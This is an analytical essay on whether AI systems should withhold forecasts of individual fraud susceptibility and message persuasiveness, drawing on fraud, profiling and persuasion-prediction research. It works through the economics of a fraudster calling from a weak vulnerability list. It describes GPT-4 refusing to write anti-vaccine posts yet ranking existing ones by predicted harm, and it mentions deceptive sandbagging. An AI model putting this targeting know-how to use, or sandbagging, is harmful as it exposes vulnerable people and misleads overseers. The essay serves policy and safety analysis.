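# Should capable AI systems withhold accurate predictions about human vulnerability and persuadability?

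## What these predictions are and what it means to withhold them

AI systems can estimate how likely a person is to fall for a fraud, which message will change someone's mind, how an intruder could get into a computer system, and where a rival company is weak. These predictions are dual-use, because the same prediction can help protect the people it concerns or help someone exploit them. This raises the question of whether a system that can make such predictions accurately should sometimes withhold them.

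Suppose a model predicts that Joan Price, an invented 74-year-old pensioner who lives alone, has a 12% chance of falling for a telephone scam in the next four years. A real questionnaire would support roughly that figure. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg et al., 2026) followed 304 Americans who had answered six questions in 2018 about how they felt about their money and handled it. By 2022, 12 of the 96 people with the highest scores had reported a fraud, compared with 2 of the 103 with the lowest. These numbers are small, with only 19 victims in all. The survey also counted every kind of fraud, so 12% is probably high for telephone scams alone.

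If Joan's score goes to her bank's fraud team, the team can hold an unusual payment and call her before the money leaves. NICE Actimize's *Identify Scam Vulnerabilities With IFM* already advertises a product that picks out customers likely to fall for scams, and a framework in Retail Banker International recommends raising the alarm level on a suspicious transaction when the customer has a high "susceptibility score". A forecast can also save the team a lot of work. According to University College Dublin's *Protecting older adults against financial exploitation* (2021), one large institution's existing system raised 19,395 alerts on the accounts of clients over 70, of which analysts judged only 74 truly suspicious. The university's model raised 8,340, caught 66 of the 74 and found three cases the analysts had missed. Still, fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts was a real case.

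Suppose a fraudster gets the score and rings Joan first. Something close to this happened at the American data broker Epsilon, whose algorithms predicted which of 100 million households would respond to a mailing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* describes how two employees sold lists of likely responders to senders of fake prize letters. One buyer took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people. Fraudsters also make their own rough predictions. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* cites an experiment with automated messages from fictitious targets, in which scammers preferred to engage with an older widow.

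Officials in England use the same kind of list to protect people. They collect "suckers lists", some seized from criminals, and pass the names to local councils so that someone can warn the people on them. BBC's *Trading Standards teams 'struggling to visit' scam victims* reported that 86,556 people had been referred since 2013, but only 30% had received a visit.

### Four kinds of forecast

Joan's score is a susceptibility forecast, an estimate of how likely a given person is to be deceived, exploited or harmed in a given way. Banks use such forecasts to protect customers, and fraudsters use them to choose victims. Joan is the forecast subject, the person the forecast is about. She did not ask for it and may not know it exists.

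A persuasion forecast estimates how much a message would change the beliefs or behaviour of a person or group. A college can use one to find the reminder that gets students to claim financial aid, and a dishonest campaign can use one to find the lie that sways the most voters. The campaign can also use forecasts to plan manipulation, which is influence that exploits people's weaknesses instead of giving them reasons.

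Security exposure means the ways someone could breach a computer system or organisation, and how likely each is to be used. A hospital's engineers can use a forecast of it to repair the most likely way in, and a ransom gang can use the same forecast to break in first. The forecast subject, here the hospital, can often remove the weakness once it learns of it. This is harder for Joan, because a software update can't fix loneliness or negative life events, which *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (2026) lists among the known predictors of fraud risk in older people.

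Forecasts of competitor weakness predict where a rival firm is likely to lose customers, run short of cash or fail to deliver. Lenders and customers can use them to help the firm recover, or to protect themselves if it does not. A dominant company can use them to time a price cut that drives the firm out of business. Misuse is harder to identify here than with the other kinds of forecast, because much ordinary competition consists of finding a rival's weak point and offering something better. This benefits customers even though it hurts the rival, so harm to the rival does not by itself show misuse.

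The two types of AI system that matter most here are language models and recommender systems. A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large amounts of writing. Further training enables it to follow instructions and answer questions. It can produce any of these forecasts on request, even if nobody built it for that purpose. Developers can also adapt one to a single forecasting job. *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026), for example, describes small language models trained on invented scam conversations to re-estimate the danger as each new message arrives. A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or buy. It acts on these forecasts but seldom displays them.

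### Risk scores and uplift scores

Joan's 12% is a risk score, an estimate of how likely an outcome is for a person if nobody acts to change it. An uplift score is an estimate of how much a particular action, such as sending an offer or a warning, would change that person's outcome:

uplift = E[Y if treated − Y if not treated, given X]

Y is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. "Y if treated" is the outcome a person would have after the action, and "Y if not treated" is the outcome the same person would have without it. X is what the forecaster knows about the person beforehand, such as age or past purchases. E is the expected value, the average over people who share the same X. Because Y is either 0 or 1, its average is a probability, so the uplift is the probability of the event with the action minus the probability without it.

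Shopper A has a 5% chance of buying without an offer and a 25% chance with one, while shopper B's chances are 60% and 61%. B has a much higher risk score (the "risk" here is a purchase), but A's uplift is 20 percentage points and B's is 1. A shop that sends 100 offers to people like A can expect 20 extra sales, while 100 offers to people like B bring one. The shop may not notice the difference, because about 61 of the 100 people like B will buy after getting the offer, which will make the campaign seem very successful.

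Firms and public bodies do make the mistake of targeting people by their risk rather than by how they would respond. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments to show that the customers most likely to leave a company are not necessarily the ones worth trying to keep. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied randomised trials in which New York community colleges reminded students to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43%. Using a limited budget to remind the students least likely to file did very badly, even though they seemed to need the reminders most. Students with middling chances of filing responded best, and reminding a well-chosen half of the students would have delivered about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

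Uplift can also be negative. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (Kou, 2026) applies four categories that analysts commonly use to a Singapore programme that monitors patients' blood pressure at home. "Persuadables" do well only with the programme, "sure things" do well regardless, "lost causes" do badly regardless, and "sleeping dogs" do worse because of it. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted uplift, the share with controlled blood pressure was 19 percentage points higher in the programme than outside it, compared with 5 points higher for patients overall. In the bottom tenth, the share was 7 points lower in the programme, but that estimate was too imprecise to establish that the programme harmed anyone. Patients did not join at random, so some of the 19-point difference may reflect who enrolled.

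Uplift is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. A risk score needs only historical records, but an uplift score needs an experiment, or at least a comparison between similar people who did and did not get the treatment. Any organisation that sends millions of messages and records the replies is well placed to run such an experiment, whether its purposes are good or bad.

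For the fraudster, the two predictions are nearly the same. Joan will not pay a caller who never rings, so her chance of paying after the call equals the uplift of the call. The bank has a harder problem because it needs to know how much a warning would help her. Local officials visited John Pearce, 67, one of the people in the BBC's article, after his name turned up on a suckers list. He kept answering the letters, and had spent more than £4,000 on catalogue goods in the hope of a prize. Nobody can tell what he would have done without the visit, but a high risk score does not guarantee that a warning will work. So a plain susceptibility forecast may be more useful to someone who wants to rob Joan than to someone who wants to protect her.

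That asymmetry depends on the form of protection. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reviews evidence that a risk score can substitute for an uplift score, and sometimes outperform it, when effects are small and hard to measure but tend to increase with risk. Call blockers look like a promising case for using risk scores. Staffordshire County Council's *Trading Standards Intercept Telephone Lists Used By Scammers* describes offering them to residents on intercepted lists and reports that they stop up to 95% of nuisance calls. A blocker should most help people who would otherwise have fallen for the calls, and it doesn't rely on them following advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that there can also be moral reasons to start with those at greatest risk even when others would gain more.

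### What "accurate" means

A forecast can be accurate in two ways, and a model may achieve one without the other. One is ranking accuracy, which is how well the model gives higher scores to people who go on to have the outcome than to people who don't. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person who had the outcome higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The six-question scale in the fraud study reached 0.70.

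Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the outcome happens. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, explains that if a model gives patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of such patients should die. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show that a model can rank patients well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Their example model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change. But the probabilities would be so low that even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against the more thorough operation.

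A fraudster working down a call list needs only the ranking, but Joan's daughter, who is deciding whether to take over her mother's accounts, needs the 12% to be accurate. A badly calibrated model could therefore mislead the family and still be useful to the fraudster.

Even a model that performs respectably overall is a less reliable guide to one person than its precise estimates suggest. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to the same 6,087 patients with suspected blood clots in the leg. The AUROCs all fell between 0.81 and 0.84, but for one patient, two of the models put the probability of a clot at 36% and 37%, and another put it at 3%. Poor calibration explained part of the spread across patients, but estimates differed between well-calibrated models too. Even a correct probability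 leaves the outcome for one person uncertain. In the fraud study, 84 of the 96 people in the top group reported no fraud.

### What counts as withholding

A system withholds a prediction when it could give one but declines to. For example, a chatbot is withholding if it can estimate Joan's chance of paying a scammer but refuses to tell the user. This is true even if it refuses before working out the number, because it could have done so.

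Withholding a forecast is different from never making one. A bank that never builds a scoring model has no forecasts to withhold, and none that a thief could steal or a court could demand. The possibility of a court demand gives banks a reason to hesitate before building one. Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts may shape lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. But without a model, the fraud team has no forecast to act on when Joan's payment comes up.

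Restricting the use of a forecast means giving it to someone on conditions. The bank might show Joan's score to its fraud team but not to the staff who sell investments. If the sales staff ask for the score and are refused, the bank has withheld it from them, but the fraud team can still use it.

Giving a false forecast is deception, whatever the motive. A system lies if it tells a suspicious caller that Joan is at low risk when its own estimate is high. It is also deceptive for a system to pass off a deliberately poor answer as its best effort. Anthropic takes this position in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which the company asks Claude to be open about any way in which it is not helping, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", though Claude may keep its reasons to itself. By that standard,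 offering only a general statement about pensioners who live alone would be acceptable, provided the system makes clear that it is withholding the individual estimate.

Three parties can withhold a prediction. The first is the model itself, if it is a language model that has learned to refuse some requests. Epsilon's algorithms could not have withheld predictions, because a conventional scoring program returns a number for any record it receives.

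The developer, the company that trains the model, can also withhold predictions, by deciding what the model will decline or by not offering a capability to the public. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and the order of authority the constitution sets out among Anthropic, the "operators" that build products on Claude, and users. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model follows instructions from users and businesses building on it, except in specific categories that require it to refuse or give a safer answer.

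The third party is the business that deploys the system, such as Joan's bank. It decides which employees see her score and whether anyone outside the bank can buy it. It also tends to have information that the model lacks. If a fraudster claims to work on the bank's fraud team, the bank can check its payroll, while a language model usually has only the conversation to go on.

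## Predicting who is vulnerable

Forecasting Joan's susceptibility would usually take four steps. Someone collects data on her behaviour, such as forum posts, purchases or conversations with a chatbot. A program infers traits from the data, for example that she is in her seventies, lives alone and worries about money. A second program, trained on records of people who later lost money to fraud and people who did not, calculates how much weight to give each trait. It then uses those weights to combine Joan's traits into a score.

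Real numbers make the last two steps easy to follow. Leguizamon and colleagues asked people six questions directly, each worth one to three points, so they didn't need to infer the answers. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for turning such totals into probabilities. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a later fraud by 1.62. Suppose someone with 8 points has a 5% chance, which is close to what the study observed among people with 8 or 9. That person's odds are 1 to 19. If Joan has 10 points, her odds are 1.62 × 1.62 = 2.62 times as high, or 2.62 to 19, which is a 12% chance.

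The 1.62 is uncertain because the study had only 19 victims. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.25 to 2.15, and using those two values in the same calculation gives Joan a range of 8% to 20%.

Someone can take a shortcut by pasting a person's posts into a language model and asking how likely that person is to fall for a scam. A model that doesn't refuse will produce a number even though nobody trained it on fraud victims, but nobody will know whether the number is calibrated. A forecaster who wants a tested score still has to go through the steps of developing and testing one, and can lose accuracy at each step.

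### Inferring traits from posts and chats

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) gave the best-known early demonstration that personal attributes can be predicted from Facebook likes. They trained simple statistical models on the likes of about 58,000 American volunteers, many of whom had also filled in questionnaires. The models reached an AUROC of 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men and 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans, but personality was harder to predict.

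Such models needed a large set of people whose traits the researchers already knew. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* points out that language models do not, because they have already learned the relevant associations from their general training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne based on a comment about getting stuck behind a "hook turn" on the way to work, because drivers there make that manoeuvre. The researchers estimated that using the models cost a hundredth as much as using human profilers. Running the comments through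 a commercial anonymiser first reduced accuracy on location only from about 86% to 55%.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look. The researchers could not ask the Reddit users who they were, so they inferred personal attributes from the comments and dropped the labels they were least sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader on attributes that the comments gave clues to. Later systems collect far more information. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes one, also built on GPT-4, that compiled an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user.

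In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had also reported their age, gender and country, which let them check a model's inferences. After filtering out messages in which people described themselves directly, they asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to infer all three. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5% of a person's history.

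The errors followed stereotypes. Technical questions led the model to guess that a user was male, and fluent English led it to guess American. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A fraudster using it to find pensioners would have missed Joan. Llama 3.3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer one would probably do better. More data would help too. For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Searches were better for inferring religion and income, while chats were better for age, education and voting preference.

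Personality is harder to infer. Psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate these traits from Facebook status updates and compared the results with people's own questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. This matched the accuracy of models trained specifically for the task. But if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, estimates with a correlation of 0.29 would place a person in the correct half of the population for a trait only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

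There is little sign of improvement since then, although researchers have mostly tested small or older models. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models the transcripts of 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation with any questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an earlier study of written text with correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same interviews through a model repeatedly, it gave very similar ratings each time, and a buyer of such a system could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

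### Simulating a particular person

Much richer material improves some predictions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. In the current version of the paper, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, each person's material except the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer as that person would.

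People do not answer surveys consistently, so the researchers repeated the measures two weeks later to see how well the participants could predict themselves.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the money games (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer, or its average | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
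| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Predictions based on traits such as age, sex and race were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Adding the two-hour interview and other survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency. Personality estimates improved as well, with the average error on a five-point scale falling from 0.65 to 0.47. A forecaster may not need the full interview, since accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each one.

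The extra material did not improve predictions in the money games, in which people decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or how far to trust one. No simulation did meaningfully better than predicting the average choice for everybody. The simulated players were too rational, choosing the most profitable option more often than real people did. This failure matters for Joan because falling for a scam is closer to a trust game than to an opinion survey. Two hours of conversation might show how she feels about strangers and money but not whether she would send money to a stranger.

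Observed behaviour may be more useful than anything people say about themselves. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model accurately predicted a person's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use. Three of them have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

### What predicts falling for a fraud

The most direct way to find out who falls for scams is to simulate one. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. In late 2021 they contacted 644 older people around Chicago, with an average age of 86, about supposed suspicious activity on their benefits file. About two-thirds didn't answer the calls or ring back. Another 97 people engaged but were suspicious, and 106, or 16.4%, went along with it, meaning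 they either raised no doubts or gave away personal information. Nearly 5% of the whole sample gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The people who went along knew less about scams and had lower financial literacy than the suspicious group. The three groups did not differ detectably in age, education, income, trust, loneliness or past experience of fraud, even though loneliness is often listed as a risk factor. Dementia was more common among those who went along (14%) than among the suspicious (4%). It was just as common among people who never engaged, so some vulnerable people may have escaped only because the caller didn't reach them.

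Even the differences that appeared were too small to tell individuals apart. Financial literacy averaged 73 out of 100 among people who went along and 80 among those who were suspicious, but scores varied widely within both groups. Financial literacy would separate the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.62, based on the reported averages and spreads and assuming normal distributions.

Most people would first ask about Joan's age, but the evidence on age conflicts. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, sent 182 adults two fake phishing emails a day for a month without telling them. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or handing over information. Older people were more susceptible, particularly those who had weaker working memory and carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises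 the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (Formisano, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 1,086 people sorted real emails from phishing, and found that older participants did better. However, all the participants knew they were taking a test, and their average age was only 31, so "older" often meant middle-aged and experienced at work.

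Survey data are also mixed. In *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society*, people over 65 reported less fraud than younger people in the raw figures, but more after adjustment for other differences between the groups. Which result is more useful depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knows only that Joan is over 65 should use the raw figure, which would put her at below-average risk.

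Formisano and colleagues found that age was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of only 0.25. The correlation was 0.19 for computer knowledge, 0.07 for having taken an anti-phishing course, and no higher than 0.08 for any personality trait. Impulsivity had no detectable relation to how many phishing emails people caught. The researchers also sorted participants into "Aware" and "High-Risk" users, but most were High-Risk, so the label would do little to narrow a search for vulnerable people. Even a direct test of the skill is a weak predictor. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also had their participants rate emails in a laboratory task, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with behaviour at home.

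Studies of actual victims find some larger differences. In *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, each additional point on a gullibility scale multiplied the odds of having been a victim by 2.57, though all the confirmed victims were students. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017) surveyed 151 older Canadians in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*. Victims reported lower cognitive ability and conscientiousness than non-victims, but the two groups did not differ demographically. However, both studies questioned victims after the fraud, and someone who has just lost their savings may well rate themselves as more gullible or forgetful than they would have a week earlier.

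Knowing about fraud seems to help. *In their own words* looked at people who had faced an attempted fraud. Among those who used what they knew about fraud to judge the approach, 15.3% became victims, compared with 35.6% of those who did not. Hindsight could affect this result too, since people who spot a fraud tend to credit their own knowledge. But the result fits the Chicago experiment, where awareness of scams separated the groups more clearly than anything else.

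Combining several weak predictors has not produced a strong one. *Personal, environmental and behavioral predictors associated with online fraud victimization among adults* reports a model that used social media habits, risky online behaviour and attitudes such as overconfidence. The model explained 7.6% of the variation in who had been a victim, by a common measure, and classified 62% of people correctly.

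Inferring the traits from text weakens the forecast further. Suppose that a language model estimates people's agreeableness from their posts with a correlation of 0.3, and that agreeableness correlates with missing phishing emails at 0.08, as in the data of Formisano and colleagues. If the posts are informative about phishing only through that trait, the two correlations multiply:

0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024

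Personality profiling looks like a poor way to build a list of victims, though a model might find better clues in the text, such as a mention of a prize letter. A fraudster would do much better to ring people. In the Chicago experiment, 106 of the 203 people who spoke to the caller (52%) went along, so whether someone would talk at all predicted compliance better than any trait the researchers measured.

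### The limits of predicting individual lives

Other events in people's lives have also proved hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15 (Salganik et al., 2020). They had data on more than 4,000 families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables.

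The challenge predated modern language models, and the interview simulations show that richer material can improve some predictions. But the improvement was in predicting opinions and personality, and the money games are a better analogy for fraud. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been so hard to predict. They concluded that researchers should expect unpredictability in many tasks like this, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

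Fraud is also hard to predict because it depends on what somebody else decides to do. A very trusting person may never lose any money because no fraudster happens to call. The forecast itself can change the outcome. If criminals get a list of high scorers, they will call those people more often and take more of their money, which will make the list seem more accurate than it was. A competent fraud team with the same list would prevent some of those losses, making the forecast seem less accurate.

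*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) objects to using such forecasts for any decisions about individuals. It argues that these systems share recurring flaws: social outcomes are hard to predict, the data often measure a stand-in for what the organisation cares about, and people have little chance to contest the result. It holds that whoever deploys such a system must show that it avoids these problems. This is a strong argument against a bank restricting Joan's account because of a score. It gives much less protection against a fraudster, who doesn't have to justify a decision to anyone and can make money from a forecast that is usually wrong.

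### How accurate a forecast has to be

Suppose 2% of 10,000 people will lose money to fraud in the next year. A test flags 80% of the future victims (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Will lose money | Will not lose money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged people, or 14%, are future victims. The test is right about most victims and most non-victims, but non-victims outnumber victims 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among non-victims produces many false alarms.

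A flagged list on which 14% of people are future victims is excellent for a fraudster. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future victims are the people who would pay this particular caller. The fraudster would find one victim in 50 calls by calling at random, but one in about seven by calling from the list. If a call costs $20 in time and a victim pays $500, a random call brings in $10 on average, which is less than it costs, while a call to someone on the list brings in $70.

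Even a much less accurate test could make the scheme profitable. When Leguizamon and colleagues treated the top third of scores on the six-question scale as high risk, it had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 71%. Applied to the same 10,000 people, it would flag about 2,970, of whom 126, or 4.2%, would be future victims. Each call would then bring in just over $21 on average, barely enough for a profit. These prices are invented, but a weak test could have the same effect on any fraud that is slightly unprofitable when aimed at random.

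A false alarm wastes little of the fraudster's time, because it usually ends when the person hangs up. The 40 missed victims don't matter much to the fraudster either, as there are plenty of other people to call. False alarms waste more time in a fraud that takes weeks of friendly conversation before anyone asks for money, so that kind of fraudster needs a more accurate list or a way to hold the conversations with less effort.

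A protective agency using the first test would burden 980 people needlessly. For some, that means an unwanted visit or a delayed payment, and for others it could mean relatives taking control of their money. The agency would also miss 40 victims, which is a serious failure, and those victims may be less careful if told they are at low risk. If a visit prevents only one fraud in four, the agency must make 1,140 visits to prevent 40 frauds, or about 28 visits for each, while the fraudster needs about seven calls for each victim.

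Exploitation therefore usually needs less accuracy than protection does. The difference is largest when protection is intrusive, and it mostly disappears for something like a leaflet, which an agency could send to all 10,000 people without using a score. A fraudster would still want to buy the list in this example, even though it is wrong about six out of every seven people on it. This undermines the argument that susceptibility forecasts can be released freely because they are too inaccurate to do much harm.

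## Predicting which message will persuade, and whom

Suppose Joan's bank has ten draft warnings about telephone scams and can send only one. It wants to know which warning would get the most customers to hang up on a fraudster, and it might also want to know whether Joan and her neighbour would respond better to different warnings. Language models are fairly good at comparing messages, but so far they are poor at predicting which people a message will persuade. A fraudster choosing between ten scripts could ask the same model the same questions.

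### Simulating an experiment

The bank could find the best warning by sending each one to a few thousand randomly chosen customers and comparing the results. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer tested whether a language model could predict the results of such experiments without any participants. They released a preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in August 2024 and published an expanded version in Nature in July 2026. Their main model was GPT-4, a 2023 model that is very old by late-2026 standards.

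They described an imaginary American to GPT-4, including details such as age, gender and political party. They then gave it the message that real participants had read and asked how this person would answer the survey question that followed. After repeating this for many imaginary people, chosen to resemble the American population, they averaged the answers in each condition and subtracted:

predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it

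For example, if simulated customers rate their willingness to hang up on a stranger at 62 out of 100 after reading a warning and at 58 without it, the predicted effect is 4 points. This is an uplift score for a whole population instead of one person. The bank can rank all ten warnings this way.

The Nature version covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects to predict. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. The preprint, which covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants, reported a correlation of 0.85.

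A rough calculation shows what a correlation like that is worth. Suppose the true effects of the ten warnings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who picks the warning with the highest forecast can expect that advantage multiplied by the correlation:

expected gain over a random choice = correlation × 1.54 × 2 points

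A perfect forecaster would gain 3.1 points, and one with a correlation of 0.85 would gain 2.6.

The figure of 0.85 is probably too optimistic for the bank, though. It pools effects from very different experiments, and it should be easier to tell a strong intervention in one study from a weak one in another than to tell ten similar warnings apart. The Nature version includes a test closer to the bank's problem, based on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that each compare many ways of achieving the same goal. The correlations were lower there, but still comparable to those for experts' pooled forecasts.

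GPT-4 does not seem to have simply repeated results from its training data. Its predictions were just as useful for studies that had not been published or posted online when that data ended. Predictions from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also correlated strongly with the real effects.

Language models quickly became able to predict the results of behavioural experiments. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.07, GPT-4's at 0.89, and the combined forecasts of 119 human experts at 0.87. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants reproduced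 the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments. Most published tests still use old or small models, so the best current models may well do better.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were around twice the real size. Inflated estimates can still rank messages correctly, which is all a fraudster choosing a script needs. But they would mislead the bank if it were deciding whether a warning was worth the cost of posting. The bank could halve the estimates, but only if it had reason to think that GPT-4 exaggerated the effects of the bank's own messages to the same degree.

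### Ranking harmful messages

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether someone could use these forecasts to cause harm. GPT-4 refused to write messages discouraging people from getting a COVID-19 vaccine, but it did predict how existing social media posts would affect people's intention to get vaccinated. Its predictions correlated at 0.49 with the results of an earlier experiment in which people had seen the posts. The five posts that GPT-4 predicted would be most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 points in that experiment.

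By the formula above, a correlation of 0.49 gives a propagandist about half the advantage of perfect foresight, at almost no cost. The refusal to write new posts did little to prevent this, because the internet already has plenty of anti-vaccine posts. Without the predictions, a propagandist would have to run an experiment or wait to see what spreads to find out which posts work. The 2.77 points overstate the likely damage in one respect, because they measure what people said they intended to do straight after reading a post. Some of those people would have changed their minds again or got vaccinated anyway.

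A health agency deciding which false posts to rebut first would want the same ranking, so the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. Preventing the misuse requires a second-order guardrail, which covers ranking or testing harmful material as well as writing it. Bickley draws a similar lesson from the experiment and adds that systems may need protection against people using them to target harmful messages.

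At least one newer model refuses more reliably to write harmful material. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. Several leading models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue in favour. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 had already refused this kind of request in the vaccine test. A model that refuses to argue for a falsehood can still predict which version of it people would believe.

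### Why the model could not tell who would respond

If the bank wants to send different warnings to different customers, it needs to know how each warning's effect varies between people. If a message moves women by 5 points and men by 3, for example, the difference between the groups is 2 points. The preprint also reports how well GPT-4 predicted such differences. The correlation between the predicted and real differences was 0.16 for ethnicity, but −0.01 for gender and −0.03 for political party, which is about what random guessing would give.

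The main reason is that most of the effects barely differed between groups. When the true differences are small, the measured ones consist mostly of chance variation, which nobody can predict. Suppose 1,900 people take part in an experiment, half of them women, and half of each sex see the message. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured difference between the men's effect and the women's has a standard error of about 2.3 points, twice that of the overall effect. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 1 point from one experiment to the next, even a forecaster who knew them all exactly would reach a correlation of only

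1 / √(1² + 2.3²) = 0.40

Researchers can adjust for chance variation by dividing the raw correlation by the highest value that such variation allows. In this invented example, the adjustment would raise 0.16 to 0.40, while −0.01 and −0.03 would stay close to zero. GPT-4 may therefore have predicted differences by ethnicity better than the raw correlation suggests, but chance variation does not explain the low correlations for gender and party.

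Even a perfect forecast of small differences in how people respond would add little. If a warning moves women by 4 points and men by 3, sending it only to women raises the average effect per letter from 3.5 points to 4. In the earlier example, picking the best of ten warnings with GPT-4's help gained 2.6 points, about five times as much.

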